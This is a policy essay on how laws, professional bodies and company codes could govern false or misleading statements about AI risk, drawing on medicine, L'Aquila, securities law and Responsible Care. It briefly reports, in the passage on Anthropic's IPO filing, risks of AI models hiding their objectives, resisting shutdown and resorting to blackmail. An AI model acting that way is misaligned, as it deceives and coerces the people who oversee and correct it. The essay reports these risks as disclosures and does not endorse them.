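New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a ban on materially false or misleading statements that closely follows California's. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the penalties as up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version allowed $10 million and $30 million. New York also gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That office could settle what counts as misleading before a company is accused of misleading anyone, but a future governor could change its rules more easily than the statute.

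Federal officials have tried several times to block such laws. A budget bill in Congress included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed it in July 2025. In September 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting and telephones, suggested that it might override the laws. Bonta and 23 other attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025). That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

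SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so Congress could end the false-statement rule without mentioning it. Companies can also challenge state AI laws under the First Amendment. xAI has challenged a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. The Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group that supports the law, reports that a district court refused to suspend it and that xAI has appealed. A rule against false statements is easier to defend than a disclosure requirement, since states have long punished fraud. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to treat all false statements as unprotected. California could much more easily defend applying its rule to a misleading sales brochure than to a chief executive's essay about the future.

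### Medical misinformation under three regimes

Doctors who made false claims about COVID-19 faced a special state law, ordinary licensing boards and a private certifying body. Their cases provide the best available comparison of how the three treat the same kind of speech.

California's AB 2098, enacted in September 2022, made it unprofessional conduct for a doctor to give a patient misinformation about COVID-19, defined as false information "contradicted by contemporary scientific consensus contrary to the standard of care". It covered advice to patients, not posts, interviews or speeches. Doctors sued at once. In December 2022 one federal judge refused to suspend the law, but in January 2023 another, William Shubb, barred the state from enforcing it against the doctors and groups in the cases before him. He found the definition too vague because it was unclear who decides what the consensus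 is or when it has formed, and the science was changing quickly. The legislature repealed the law that autumn, effective January 2024. An appeals court then dismissed the remaining dispute as moot, so no higher court ruled on whether the law was constitutional.

The definition would be even worse for AI risk. Doctors at least had large vaccine trials, while AI experts disagree about whether extinction is a serious possibility. "Contrary to scientific consensus" would therefore either be meaningless or depend on the board members' own opinions.

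State medical boards could already discipline doctors for unprofessional conduct when their national federation warned in July 2021 that doctors who spread vaccine misinformation could lose their licences. About two-thirds of the boards that answered its survey later that year reported more complaints about false information, and about a fifth had disciplined someone. The law professor Richard Saver studied 3,128 disciplinary proceedings in the five most populous states between January 2020 and May 2023. He found only six that involved spreading misinformation to the public, roughly 1 in 500, and 21 that involved misinformation given to patients. Negligence was by far the most common offence.

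Some medical boards may have held back because of the First Amendment, and others because of pressure from politicians. In December 2021 Tennessee's board removed its misinformation policy from its website after a state legislator threatened to dissolve the board. Washington State's board, by contrast, charged a retired eye doctor, Richard Eggleston, over his newspaper columns. A doctor's risk of discipline therefore depended on which state had issued the licence and who held power there.

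The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) is a private non-profit that certifies specialists. It cannot take away a licence, but many hospitals and insurers want doctors to hold its certificate. In 2021 it said that spreading misinformation put certification at risk. In 2022 it began proceedings against Pierre Kory and Paul Marik, who led a group that promoted the antiparasitic drug ivermectin for COVID-19, and it revoked their certificates in August 2024. It later revoked the certificates of Peter McCullough, a cardiologist, over statements about vaccines. Three well-known revocations are very few for a body that certifies about a quarter of American doctors, but all three involved public statements, which AB 2098 did not cover.

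A medical association sued ABIM and two other certifying boards in 2022, claiming that their threats violated the First Amendment. In June 2024 a federal appeals court revived part of the case on procedural grounds, without deciding whether a private board can violate the First Amendment. To win on that claim, the association would have to show that the boards acted for or with the government. In an earlier suit, internists who objected to paying to keep their certificates argued that ABIM was breaking antitrust law, and another appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2021.

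ABIM could therefore punish claims that a state board would hesitate to punish, and it paid more attention to evidence than most employers do. Critics object that ABIM sold the certificate and also judged the doctors who attacked mainstream medicine, and that courts gave those doctors little help. An AI body with similar power would have no clinical trials to check statements against, so it should punish only false statements of fact.

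### Europe's Article 10

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression against interference by public authorities, but it allows more restrictions than the First Amendment. A state may restrict speech if the restriction is set out in law, serves a listed aim such as public safety, health or other people's reputation, and is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights, which applies the convention in 46 countries, therefore asks whether a penalty was proportionate.

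The closest case to a warning about AI is *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), which concerned microwave ovens. Hans Ulrich Hertel, a Swiss scientist, had helped write a paper claiming that microwaved food changed volunteers' blood in ways that could be dangerous. A magazine ran his claims beside a picture of the Grim Reaper. A trade association of appliance makers sued, and Swiss judges, applying a law on unfair competition, ordered him to stop saying that microwaved food endangered health. The European court found that the order violated Article 10. Most scientists thought he was wrong, but the court considered it unreasonable to limit debate to accepted ideas on a subject where certainty was unlikely.

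The court gives doctors less freedom to speak. In *Bielau v. Austria* (2024) it accepted a disciplinary fine for a doctor who had claimed on his website that vaccines do not work. He had made flat assertions on a medical question, patients were likely to trust him as a doctor, and the penalty was mild. A member of a regulated AI profession in Europe might face a small fine for stating a baseless claim as fact, but the ruling in Hertel's case would protect a minority view on an open question.

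Article 10 can also apply indirectly to private employers, because the state must protect people's expression from interference by others. In *Heinisch v. Germany* (2011), a nurse was dismissed after reporting poor conditions at her care home to prosecutors. The court found that Germany had violated her rights because German courts had upheld the dismissal. American courts could not reach the same result under the First Amendment.

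### The L'Aquila earthquake

Italy went much further and prosecuted people over a reassurance. In early 2009, months of small tremors frightened residents of L'Aquila, and a local laboratory technician was publicly predicting a large earthquake. Italy's civil protection agency called a meeting of its expert commission there on 31 March. Before the meeting, the agency's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, and he agreed with a suggestion that people relax with a glass of wine. The claim about energy was wrong. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

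Relatives testified that their families usually left the house after a tremor but had stayed indoors that night because of the reassurance. In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors said their case was about a careless assessment of risk that misled the public, but headlines around the world described the verdict as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake, which nobody can do. In November 2014 an appeals court acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court upheld that ruling a year later.

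The appeals court put the responsibility on De Bernardinis, the official who had reassured the public. He had announced a scientific conclusion before the scientists met, which blurred the division of roles in the volcanologists' guidelines. An AI company makes the same mistake if its spokesperson announces that a model is safe while the safety team is still testing it. This is another reason for a company to record who approves each statement.

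The first verdict also showed how criminal penalties can drive experts away. The commission's head, the physicist Luciano Maiani, resigned in protest the next day, and others followed. Experts who stayed had a strong reason to warn too often. Suppose, for illustration, that an adviser considers prison for a mistaken reassurance 1,000 times as bad as the embarrassment of a false alarm. The adviser would then have reason to sound the alarm whenever the chance of disaster is above about 1 in 1,000, even if emptying a city on those odds is a bad idea. If a state jailed AI researchers for reassurances that turned out wrong, it would get more alarms, and each would be less informative.

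### State rules and private codes compared

| | SB 53's false-statement rule | State medical board | ABIM | US employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may face punishment | Frontier developers, though only large ones can be fined | Licensed doctors | Doctors who hold its certificate | Its own staff |
| For what | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Unprofessional conduct, within constitutional limits | False or inaccurate medical information, including in public | Whatever the contract or code forbids, unless a law protects it |
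| Proof | The Attorney General must persuade a court | A formal finding, in California on clear and convincing evidence | A committee's finding | Whatever the company requires of itself |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Fine, probation or loss of licence | Loss of the certificate | Dismissal |
| Protection against abuse | Courts, the First Amendment and the good-faith exception | Courts and the First Amendment | Internal appeal, and limited review by courts | Whistleblower and labour law |

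Employers have the lightest burden of proof, yet they can impose what is, for many people, one of the heaviest penalties. SB 53, by contrast, has strong safeguards and a fine that is very small for a large developer. A state could reasonably raise the fine because those safeguards are already in place.

### Political control and self-protection

On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower development, President Trump posted that the idea that AI will take over the world and destroy humanity "is a HOAX" (Associated Press, carried by ABC News as *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Basu writes in *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic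 and grouped it with climate change and the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia.

The First Amendment does not stop a president from giving opinions like these, but they are dangerous because he also has the power to act on them. Trump also posted that his administration had stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of its models. The Associated Press does not say that either step was a punishment for Anthropic's warnings, and there may have been other reasons. But a company in that position has to consider how the government will react to its next warning.

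Suppose Congress copied SB 53's ban word for word and gave enforcement to an agency whose head the president can dismiss. Amodei wrote that he worried a swarm of AI agents could, within 6 to 12 months, be capable of taking over the entire internet. The agency could call that materially misleading and demand Anthropic's internal emails. Anthropic would probably win, because the statement was openly labelled as a worry and the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but the case would take years and a great deal of money. Chiles had to go through three courts to win against a single state.

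An official who feared AI could just as easily commit the opposite abuse, treating every reassurance as a lie and leaving exaggerated warnings alone. Bonta's case against OpenAI is based on specific claims about testing that a court can check, which is much better than a case about tone or forecasts. But he is an elected politician, and only the Attorney General can sue for the fine under SB 53, so a friendly Attorney General could protect a company by doing nothing.

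Private bodies have a different bias, which usually leads them not to act. An employer will seldom punish its press office for a soothing statement, and a trade association will seldom criticise the members who fund it. A state can more easily act in those cases because it does not depend on the companies' fees, although it may depend on their taxes. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that the AI industry helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus. California sued anyway, which is some evidence that a state can act against its own financial interest.

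Private sanctions are also easier to escape than government ones. A researcher dismissed by OpenAI can work for a competitor, and an expelled ACM member can keep posting, but a federal ban would apply wherever that person worked. This is the strongest reason to keep governments from regulating individuals' opinions about AI risk, even if private codes handle those opinions badly.

Governments should concentrate on what companies state as fact, and a legislature that copies SB 53 could make three changes. It could say that a forecast is not a violation if the speaker labels it as a forecast and does not misstate the grounds for it. It could apply the fine to every developer the ban covers, in proportion to revenue. And it could require the Attorney General to publish reasons for declining a case when an employee has reported a false statement. The law already lets staff report false statements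 without losing their protection, and they are usually the only people who know that the statements are false.

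## Guarding a code against commercial interests

An AI company makes money from the models its staff discuss in public. It has a reason to play down their dangers, because worried customers may not buy and worried regulators may step in. Many critics believe it also profits from playing them up. If both are true, the people who write, fund and enforce a code can slant it toward understating or overstating risk.

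### The charge that fear is good for business

Some critics treat talk of extinction as advertising, because it implies that a company's product is very powerful. The State of AI, a trade site, argues that for five years such talk has set Anthropic apart from its rivals and cost it unusually little. Others suspect lobbying. In September Vice President JD Vance told reporters that companies "begging the government to regulate them" reminded him of a Trojan horse, according to an Associated Press report in Business Standard. The usual worry is that a company worth a trillion dollars can afford safety tests that would bankrupt a start-up.

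President Trump argued almost the reverse on the same day, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason to distrust them, but if the rules would ruin the companies, greed is a poor explanation for requesting them. His administration has an interest too, since data centre construction has driven much of the economic growth of his second term.

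Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has called the risks of AI overblown. When Trump phoned him during a podcast recording, the two agreed that there was excessive alarmism. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports that Huang also called the AI companies' fears a "distraction", though he added that if they could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". A slower industry would buy fewer chips, and technology stocks slipped that Monday for roughly this reason. But Nvidia was also among the companies that bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside its November listing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so it would also benefit if fear does help sell Anthropic's products.

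### What AI staff reply

The companies' replies don't settle much. Anthropic told Ghaffary that it had always been open about the benefits and risks of AI, a point its critics do not dispute. OpenAI pointed out that it had slowed parts of its model development and paused some internal training over safety concerns. This reply is stronger because pausing costs money, but outsiders could not check how long the pause lasted or what it delayed.

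Coxon anticipated the accusation in his resignation posts, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2026). He had just given up his job, so he had little reason to promote his former employer. That September, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how AI systems might escape human control, collected testimonies in which AI staff also describe the concern as sincere. People who agree to testify usually feel strongly, so the testimonies cannot show how common the view is, but they make it hard to believe that the concern is all an act.

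Sincerity answers only part of the charge, though. A press office can use an honest scientist's fear to make a model sound impressive.

A better test is to compare what staff say in public and in private. If the fear were a performance, they would sound calmer among themselves. The available accounts suggest they sound more worried. Coxon said that executives toned down their fears for the press. More than two years earlier, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report commissioned by the US government that found serious concern among staff at leading AI companies. One of the report's co-authors told Time magazine that the level of concern was "difficult to overstate". But these accounts come from people who wanted governments or companies to act, and nobody has systematically compared the companies' private and public statements.

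Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes (2017) read 187 ExxonMobil documents on climate change and found that 80 per cent of the internal ones acknowledged that it was real and caused by humans, but only 12 per cent of the company's paid newspaper editorials did. ExxonMobil disputed the method. A similar study of AI companies would need thousands of internal messages, and lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI are probably the most likely way for them to become public.

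### Funding bias in medicine

Medicine has the best measurements of how money affects what researchers report. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, reviewed 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies reported results that favoured the product 1.27 times as often and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. So if 50 of every 100 independent studies had favourable results, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones did.

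The sponsored studies did as well as the others on standard checks of method, and better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment), so sloppy work did not explain the gap. The bias must come in elsewhere, for example when a sponsor tests its drug against a weak dose of a rival's, or leaves a disappointing trial unpublished. A code that requires only that each statement be true would not prevent this kind of bias.

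The figures do not transfer directly to AI. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look good, whereas an AI company may want its model to look harmless to a hospital and powerful to an investor. The review is good evidence that funding matters, but it does not show which way funding pushes AI companies on balance.

### Do warnings raise the share price?

Investors' reactions to public statements about AI risk have been mixed. Share prices fell when the heads of the AI companies called for a slowdown in September. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, 34 per cent above the offer price, after it had published more than 90 pages of risks. That rise doesn't show that buyers liked the warnings, because newly listed shares in the United States have risen by nearly a fifth on average on their first day since 1980, and Anthropic had sold its shares at a valuation well below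 the $2 trillion discussed in early October.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and the shares rose about 7 per cent. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, argues from this that investors did not see the delay as a cost. The post fairly points out that a big index added the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy. It also notes that Anthropic had told investors in October about a delay of "more than a month". The company presented the delay as a risk before the listing and as leadership afterwards. Both descriptions could be accurate, but only the company knows the original training date.

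Some critics believe that extinction talk also helps companies by drawing attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025. People who read headlines about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This finding covers only the length of a survey, so it doesn't rule out a slower shift in attention.

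### What a share offering does to staff speech

A company preparing to sell shares to the public has a new reason to control what its staff say. Under section 5 of the US Securities Act of 1933, it may not make written offers of its shares until it has filed a prospectus with a price range (Securities Lawyer 101, 2026). The SEC interprets "offer" broadly enough to include optimistic remarks about growth, because these can excite investors before they have seen the facts. Lawyers call a breach "gun-jumping". The SEC's guide, *Quiet period*, says the restrictions last at least from when the company files its registration statement until SEC staff declare it effective. In practice, companies stay careful until about 25 days after trading starts.

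In 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders days before the company's listing. Google added the interview to its prospectus and warned that it might have to buy shares back if a court found a breach of securities law.

These rules are about selling shares, and an engineer who writes that AI could kill everyone is not normally selling any. Anthropic's own offering is good evidence of this. When Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft filing on 1 June, it announced little more than the draft's existence and said it had not yet set the number of shares or the price. While the draft was with the SEC, Hubinger posted his forecast and Amodei published his essay. The offering still went ahead, at a price above Anthropic's initial range. One case does not guarantee that the SEC will always be this lenient. A company's lawyers will also tend to recommend silence, because they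 are blamed for delays but get no credit for open debate.

The SEC exempts some routine publicity for companies that are not yet listed. eCFR's *Exemption from sections 2(a)(10) and 5(c) of the Act* covers factual business information that a company regularly releases. The company must intend the information for people such as customers and suppliers, not investors, and release it through employees who have historically done so (FindLaw, *Exemption from sections 2(a)(10) and 5(c) of the Act*). A company that has let its engineers discuss test results for years is therefore better placed to use the exemption than one that starts when it wants to sell shares. Forecasts do not count as factual information, but a statement outside the exemption is not automatically an offer.

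A company going public could include this rule in its code: "Until 25 days after trading starts, do not discuss our revenue, growth, valuation or shares in public. You may go on discussing the risks of AI, including our models, under the usual rules." Some posts would mix the two subjects. For example, "Our next model will crush every competitor, and that scares me" combines a warning with a sales pitch. A researcher should drop the comparison but could still write, "The speed at which these models improve scares me."

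Once a company is listed, Regulation FD forbids it to give important news to selected investors first. The rule covers only people acting on the company's behalf, meaning senior officials and other staff who regularly talk to market professionals or shareholders (govinfo, 2021), though the company's lawyers may cite it as a reason to stop everybody from talking. An employee who leaks in breach of a duty to the company is not acting on its behalf, but may still be dismissed, and anyone who trades on the secret may be breaking insider-trading law. A researcher's personal opinion about extinction raises neither problem.

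### What Anthropic and OpenAI have told investors

A US company selling shares must describe the main risks of buying them in a public filing. If the filing is materially misleading, investors can sue the directors, the officers who signed it, and the banks that sell the shares. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion in such a filing is not false merely because it turns out wrong, but can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. This rule closely resembles the model standard's clause on grounds and uncertainty.

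Anthropic's IPO filing became public on 26 October. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes its warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and its acknowledgement that people "within our organization" share the concern. The company told investors that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline". It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe. The risks it listed included models that resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, the company also warned that its own outspokenness about safety could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action".

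The length of the risk list in Anthropic's IPO filing is less impressive than it looks, because companies commonly list a great many risks, as Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies listings, told CBS News. An earlier draft, which Reuters saw, had 80 pages of risks out of 261, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). John Coffee of Columbia Law School says in the Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that disclosing a risk limits a company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. Companies therefore have good reason to list many risks, since adding one costs almost nothing and omitting one can be very expensive.

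Two commentators think Anthropic's IPO filing understates the danger. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and tried to sound as much like a normal business as possible. By Nolan's account, Amodei puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, so the complaint has some force. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that a prospectus covers what investors might lose and neglects everyone else. He wants AI companies to write a second prospectus for the public.

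Staff may publicly contradict what their company tells investors in its filings. If a company implies in a filing that it knows how to control its models, and its head of alignment posts that it has no plan yet, shareholders who lose money will quote the post in court. The company can silence the employee or correct the filing. Coffee says companies often amend filings before a listing and can do so quickly, so correcting the filing is the better choice. A code should say that staff need not make their personal views match the company's filings.

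OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June, so the public cannot read what it says there about catastrophic risk. In a Fortune interview reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026), Altman said that with so much to do on safety this would be an "ill-advised moment" to list. He also called a 10 per cent chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade "unacceptable". The Hindustan Times article describes his remarks on timing as a dig at Anthropic, because OpenAI had already indicated that it would probably not be ready until 2027. *Sam Altman calls 2026 an 'ill-advised moment' for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (Financial Express, 2026) adds that OpenAI's finance chief had told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027. Altman may have meant everything he said, but the company gave up little by delaying.

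### One disclosure line for a researcher with shares

Shares can be used to silence people, as in OpenAI's old exit agreements, and they also give staff a reason to care how the public sees the company. Anthropic limits how far its staff can profit from influencing that view. They could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must use a trading plan that fixes the amount, price and date of sales at least 30 days ahead, or 60 for many of them. This makes it hard to post something reassuring and sell the next day, but staff still have a reason to want a high share price.

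Suppose a researcher at a listed AI company owns 20,000 shares worth $83 each, or $1.66 million. She wants to post, "We are releasing models faster than we can learn to control them." If the post lowered the share price by 5 per cent, she would lose $83,000 on paper. The model standard, unlike NSPE's rule on paid opinions, would make her disclose the shares, and she might use the common phrase "Views my own, I hold equity." That phrase omits which company she means and whether she owns enough shares to matter.

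A fuller disclosure would be: "I work at [company] and own shares in it worth several years' pay. I have pledged a third of them to charity. I can next sell in February." The size of the holding matters, and a rough range conveys it without revealing the exact amount. The pledge may not reduce her interest, because she presumably wants her charity to get more money and, as thezvi notes, Anthropic staff who pledge shares to charity receive special voting shares. The sale date is useful only if it is close. She should not add "so this post is against my own interest", because critics who think fear sells would say the opposite and she cannot prove them wrong.

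She can therefore cut the disclosure to one sentence that fits in a short post: "I work at [company] and own shares in it worth several years' pay." A colleague who writes "Our safeguards are working well" should use the same sentence.

Readers may not know how to adjust for a disclosed interest, though. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. When this incentive was not disclosed, those advisers suggested about $20 on average. When it was disclosed, they suggested about $24, perhaps because they felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate or because they expected guessers to discount their advice. The guessers did discount it, but not by enough, and their guesses were less accurate than without disclosure. The effect could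 be smaller among AI researchers, who may care more about their reputations than strangers in a laboratory do. Still, a code should state that disclosing an interest never excuses an unfounded claim.

### Deciders without a stake

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The company has an unusual structure to back this up. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and in June Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described the five trustees as financially disinterested. The seven founders hold one share that carries 50.1 per cent of the ordinary votes, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them. But the founders own a great deal of stock, and thezvi reads the filing as letting them overrule the trust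 if employees join them.

A company could have a panel of three outsiders, rather than the trust, decide whether an employee's post broke a rule. None of them would own the company's shares or want its contracts. The board would choose one, the staff would elect another, and those two would pick the third. Each would serve a single term of, say, three years, so that nobody has to please the company to be reappointed, and the company would pay their fees in advance.

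Suppose a chief executive approves the statement "Our models cannot escape our control" a month before the company's stock market listing, and an engineer complains. A compliance officer who reports to the chief executive would find it very hard to uphold the complaint. An outside panel could uphold it if it can see the test results, but it would be slower and know less than insiders, and staff who own shares might elect a lenient member. The panel is most useful for statements by executives, and a company could reasonably handle a junior engineer's careless post without it.

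### Money for professional bodies

In 2009 the American Academy of Family Physicians accepted a six-figure grant from Coca-Cola to fund public advice on sweeteners, and a group of doctors resigned in protest. Neither side could show whether the money had changed the advice. If a professional body took money from a frontier developer and then cleared the developer's chief executive of giving a false reassurance, it would likewise be unable to show that the money had not influenced its decision.

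The following year an association of US medical societies adopted a code under which a society's president, chief executive and journal editor may not have direct financial ties to companies in their field. An AI body could adopt the same rule and also cap donations. If it had an income of $10 million and accepted no more than 2 per cent of that from any one company, a company that withdrew its support would take away at most $200,000, which would hurt the body but not close it. A company that gave 30 per cent could influence the body without making a threat.

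A cap on company donations misses other kinds of support. Companies also pay their employees' membership fees, sponsor conferences and give staff time off to sit on committees, which can be worth more than a donation. The body should count sponsorship towards the cap and publish the other support it receives. This would leave it less money for investigations, which matters for an organisation that depends on volunteers. The cap should apply equally to charities that fund campaigns about AI risk, because a body that depended on their grants would find it just as awkward to criticise an exaggerated warning.

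### Treating warnings and reassurances alike

Most drafters will agree to treat overstatements and understatements of risk equally, and then find it difficult. One check is to reverse the statement. Before deciding a complaint against "This model will certainly help someone build a weapon", the panel writes down how it would rule on "This model will never help anyone build a weapon", made on the same evidence. If it would punish one and allow the other, it has to explain the difference in its decision.

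A panel sometimes has good reason to treat false reassurance more severely than false alarm, because false reassurance can get people killed, as at L'Aquila, while a false alarm may only cost money. But false alarms can also do serious harm, and panel members will tend to think the error they personally fear is the worse one. A sensible compromise is to use the same test for both when deciding whether someone broke the code, and to consider the harm only when choosing the penalty. The panel should then count harm that happened or was clearly likely, and ignore the speaker's general view of AI.

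Even under equal rules, a company with a legal department will complain about warnings far more often than a member of the public will complain about a press release. The panel could correct for this by checking some statements without waiting for a complaint. Every three months it might pick ten official company statements about risk at random, and ten public posts by staff who have volunteered, and ask each speaker for their grounds. Volunteers will probably post more carefully than other staff, so the panel should not treat their posts as typical.

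## Checking whether a code works

A company can publish a fair code, let outsiders decide cases, and treat warnings and reassurances alike without changing how its staff talk. Testing whether a code works means comparing what people do under it with what they would have done without it. Hardly anyone has tried this for statements about AI risk. Researchers have tried it for other codes, with discouraging results for those without penalties.

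### Does reading a code change decisions?

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested a code that many AI professionals already fall under. The researchers repeated an earlier behavioural ethics experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant read 11 short scenarios and said what they would do. The researchers told some participants to consider the ACM code and gave a control group no such instruction. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly. In a release from their university (NC State, 2018), Murphy-Hill called keeping the code up to date admirable but said "we were unable to find any effect".

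The experiment is weaker evidence against codes than it sounds. Participants described what they would do in invented situations, and they faced no risk of expulsion or dismissal for a bad answer. The sample was also fairly small. If the two groups were equal in size and about half the people chose the ethical option, the groups could differ by 15 percentage points on a single scenario through chance alone. Pooling 11 scenarios helps, but the experiment could still have missed a small effect. It is still evidence against the idea that a code works simply because members have read it.

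It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that reviews software engineering research, notes that in the same data, participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same. The comparison included very few people, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics. If the effect is real, a company would do better to teach its staff about OpenAI's old exit agreements than to make them reread the rules every year.

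Two reviews of other codes suggest that enforcing a code matters more than having one. Muel Kaptein and Mark Schwartz (2008) collected 79 studies of business codes. About a third found that codes worked, about a third found no significant effect, and nearly all the rest found weak or mixed effects. The studies defined success so differently that these counts show little about whether codes work. Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño (2010) pooled more than 100 studies of unethical choices at work. Having a code made no detectable difference once they accounted for enforcement, while enforcement was associated with less misconduct. Most of this evidence comes from surveys taken at a single point in time, so the association may arise partly because rules are easier to enforce in honest workplaces.

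### Responsible Care

The best-studied industry code is Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association started in 1989 because the public had come to distrust chemical companies. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Member companies promised to follow codes on pollution, safety and other subjects. In its first decade the programme had no outside checks and no real penalties.

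*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. It used the toxic releases that about 3,600 plants reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to join, and after joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is "difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

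The whole industry was getting cleaner during those years. Michael Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production (Duke Chronicle, 2002). Someone who looked only at the members would have seen pollution fall and concluded that the code worked. AI companies' claims about their own codes have the same weakness unless they include a comparison.

The study is also limited because it relied on toxic releases, which don't measure the emergency planning or safe transport that Responsible Care also covered. Companies chose whether to join, so the researchers had to estimate what members would have done outside the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) used a method designed to deal with this self-selection on data from 1988 to 2001 for 3,278 plants. They found that members' plants released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity,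 than comparable plants. But in a companion paper, they found that membership cut the chance of an accident by more than two-thirds.

So the code seems to have failed on pollution and worked on accidents. The reason isn't clear from the figures, but a plausible one is that an explosion is immediately visible and costs the owner a lot of money, while slow emissions are harder to notice and cost the owner less. If that is right, a code on AI statements would work best on claims that events can quickly disprove, such as "our agents cannot reach the internet", and worst on vague reassurance.

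These findings describe the programme before its reform. In 2002 the industry replied to Lenox that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme "with third-party verification". Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, later praised the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says that, according to a federal government report, his work with Lenox played a direct role in the reform. He also says that effective programmes use outside pressure, from campaigners or the threat of regulation, to discipline members. The more successful ones, he says, often use third parties to check compliance.

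### Why a code without penalties can attract the worst performers

Economists call this problem adverse selection. Suppose a trade association offers AI companies a badge for promising to be honest about risk, and joining costs $2 million in fees and staff time. (All figures here are invented.) One company has just had a scandal and would gain $5 million from customers reassured by the badge. Another already has a good reputation and would gain only $1 million. If nobody checks whether members keep the promise, the company with the scandal joins and the trusted one stays out.

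Now suppose that the association audits its members and expels those who break the promise. Keeping the promise would cost the first company $10 million, because it would have to test its models properly before praising them, but it would cost the second nothing extra. The first company would pay $12 million in total for a benefit of $5 million, so it stays out. Customers can now learn something from the badge, which might make it worth $3 million to the trusted company, and that company joins.

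Michael Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) studied which companies joined four American trade association programmes, including those for chemicals and forest products. The more polluting companies tended to join where members faced no credible threat of expulsion. This pattern did not appear where an association had shown that it would expel members. The study covered only four programmes, in industries that differed in many other ways, so expulsion may not explain the whole difference. It also did not measure whether companies behaved better after joining.

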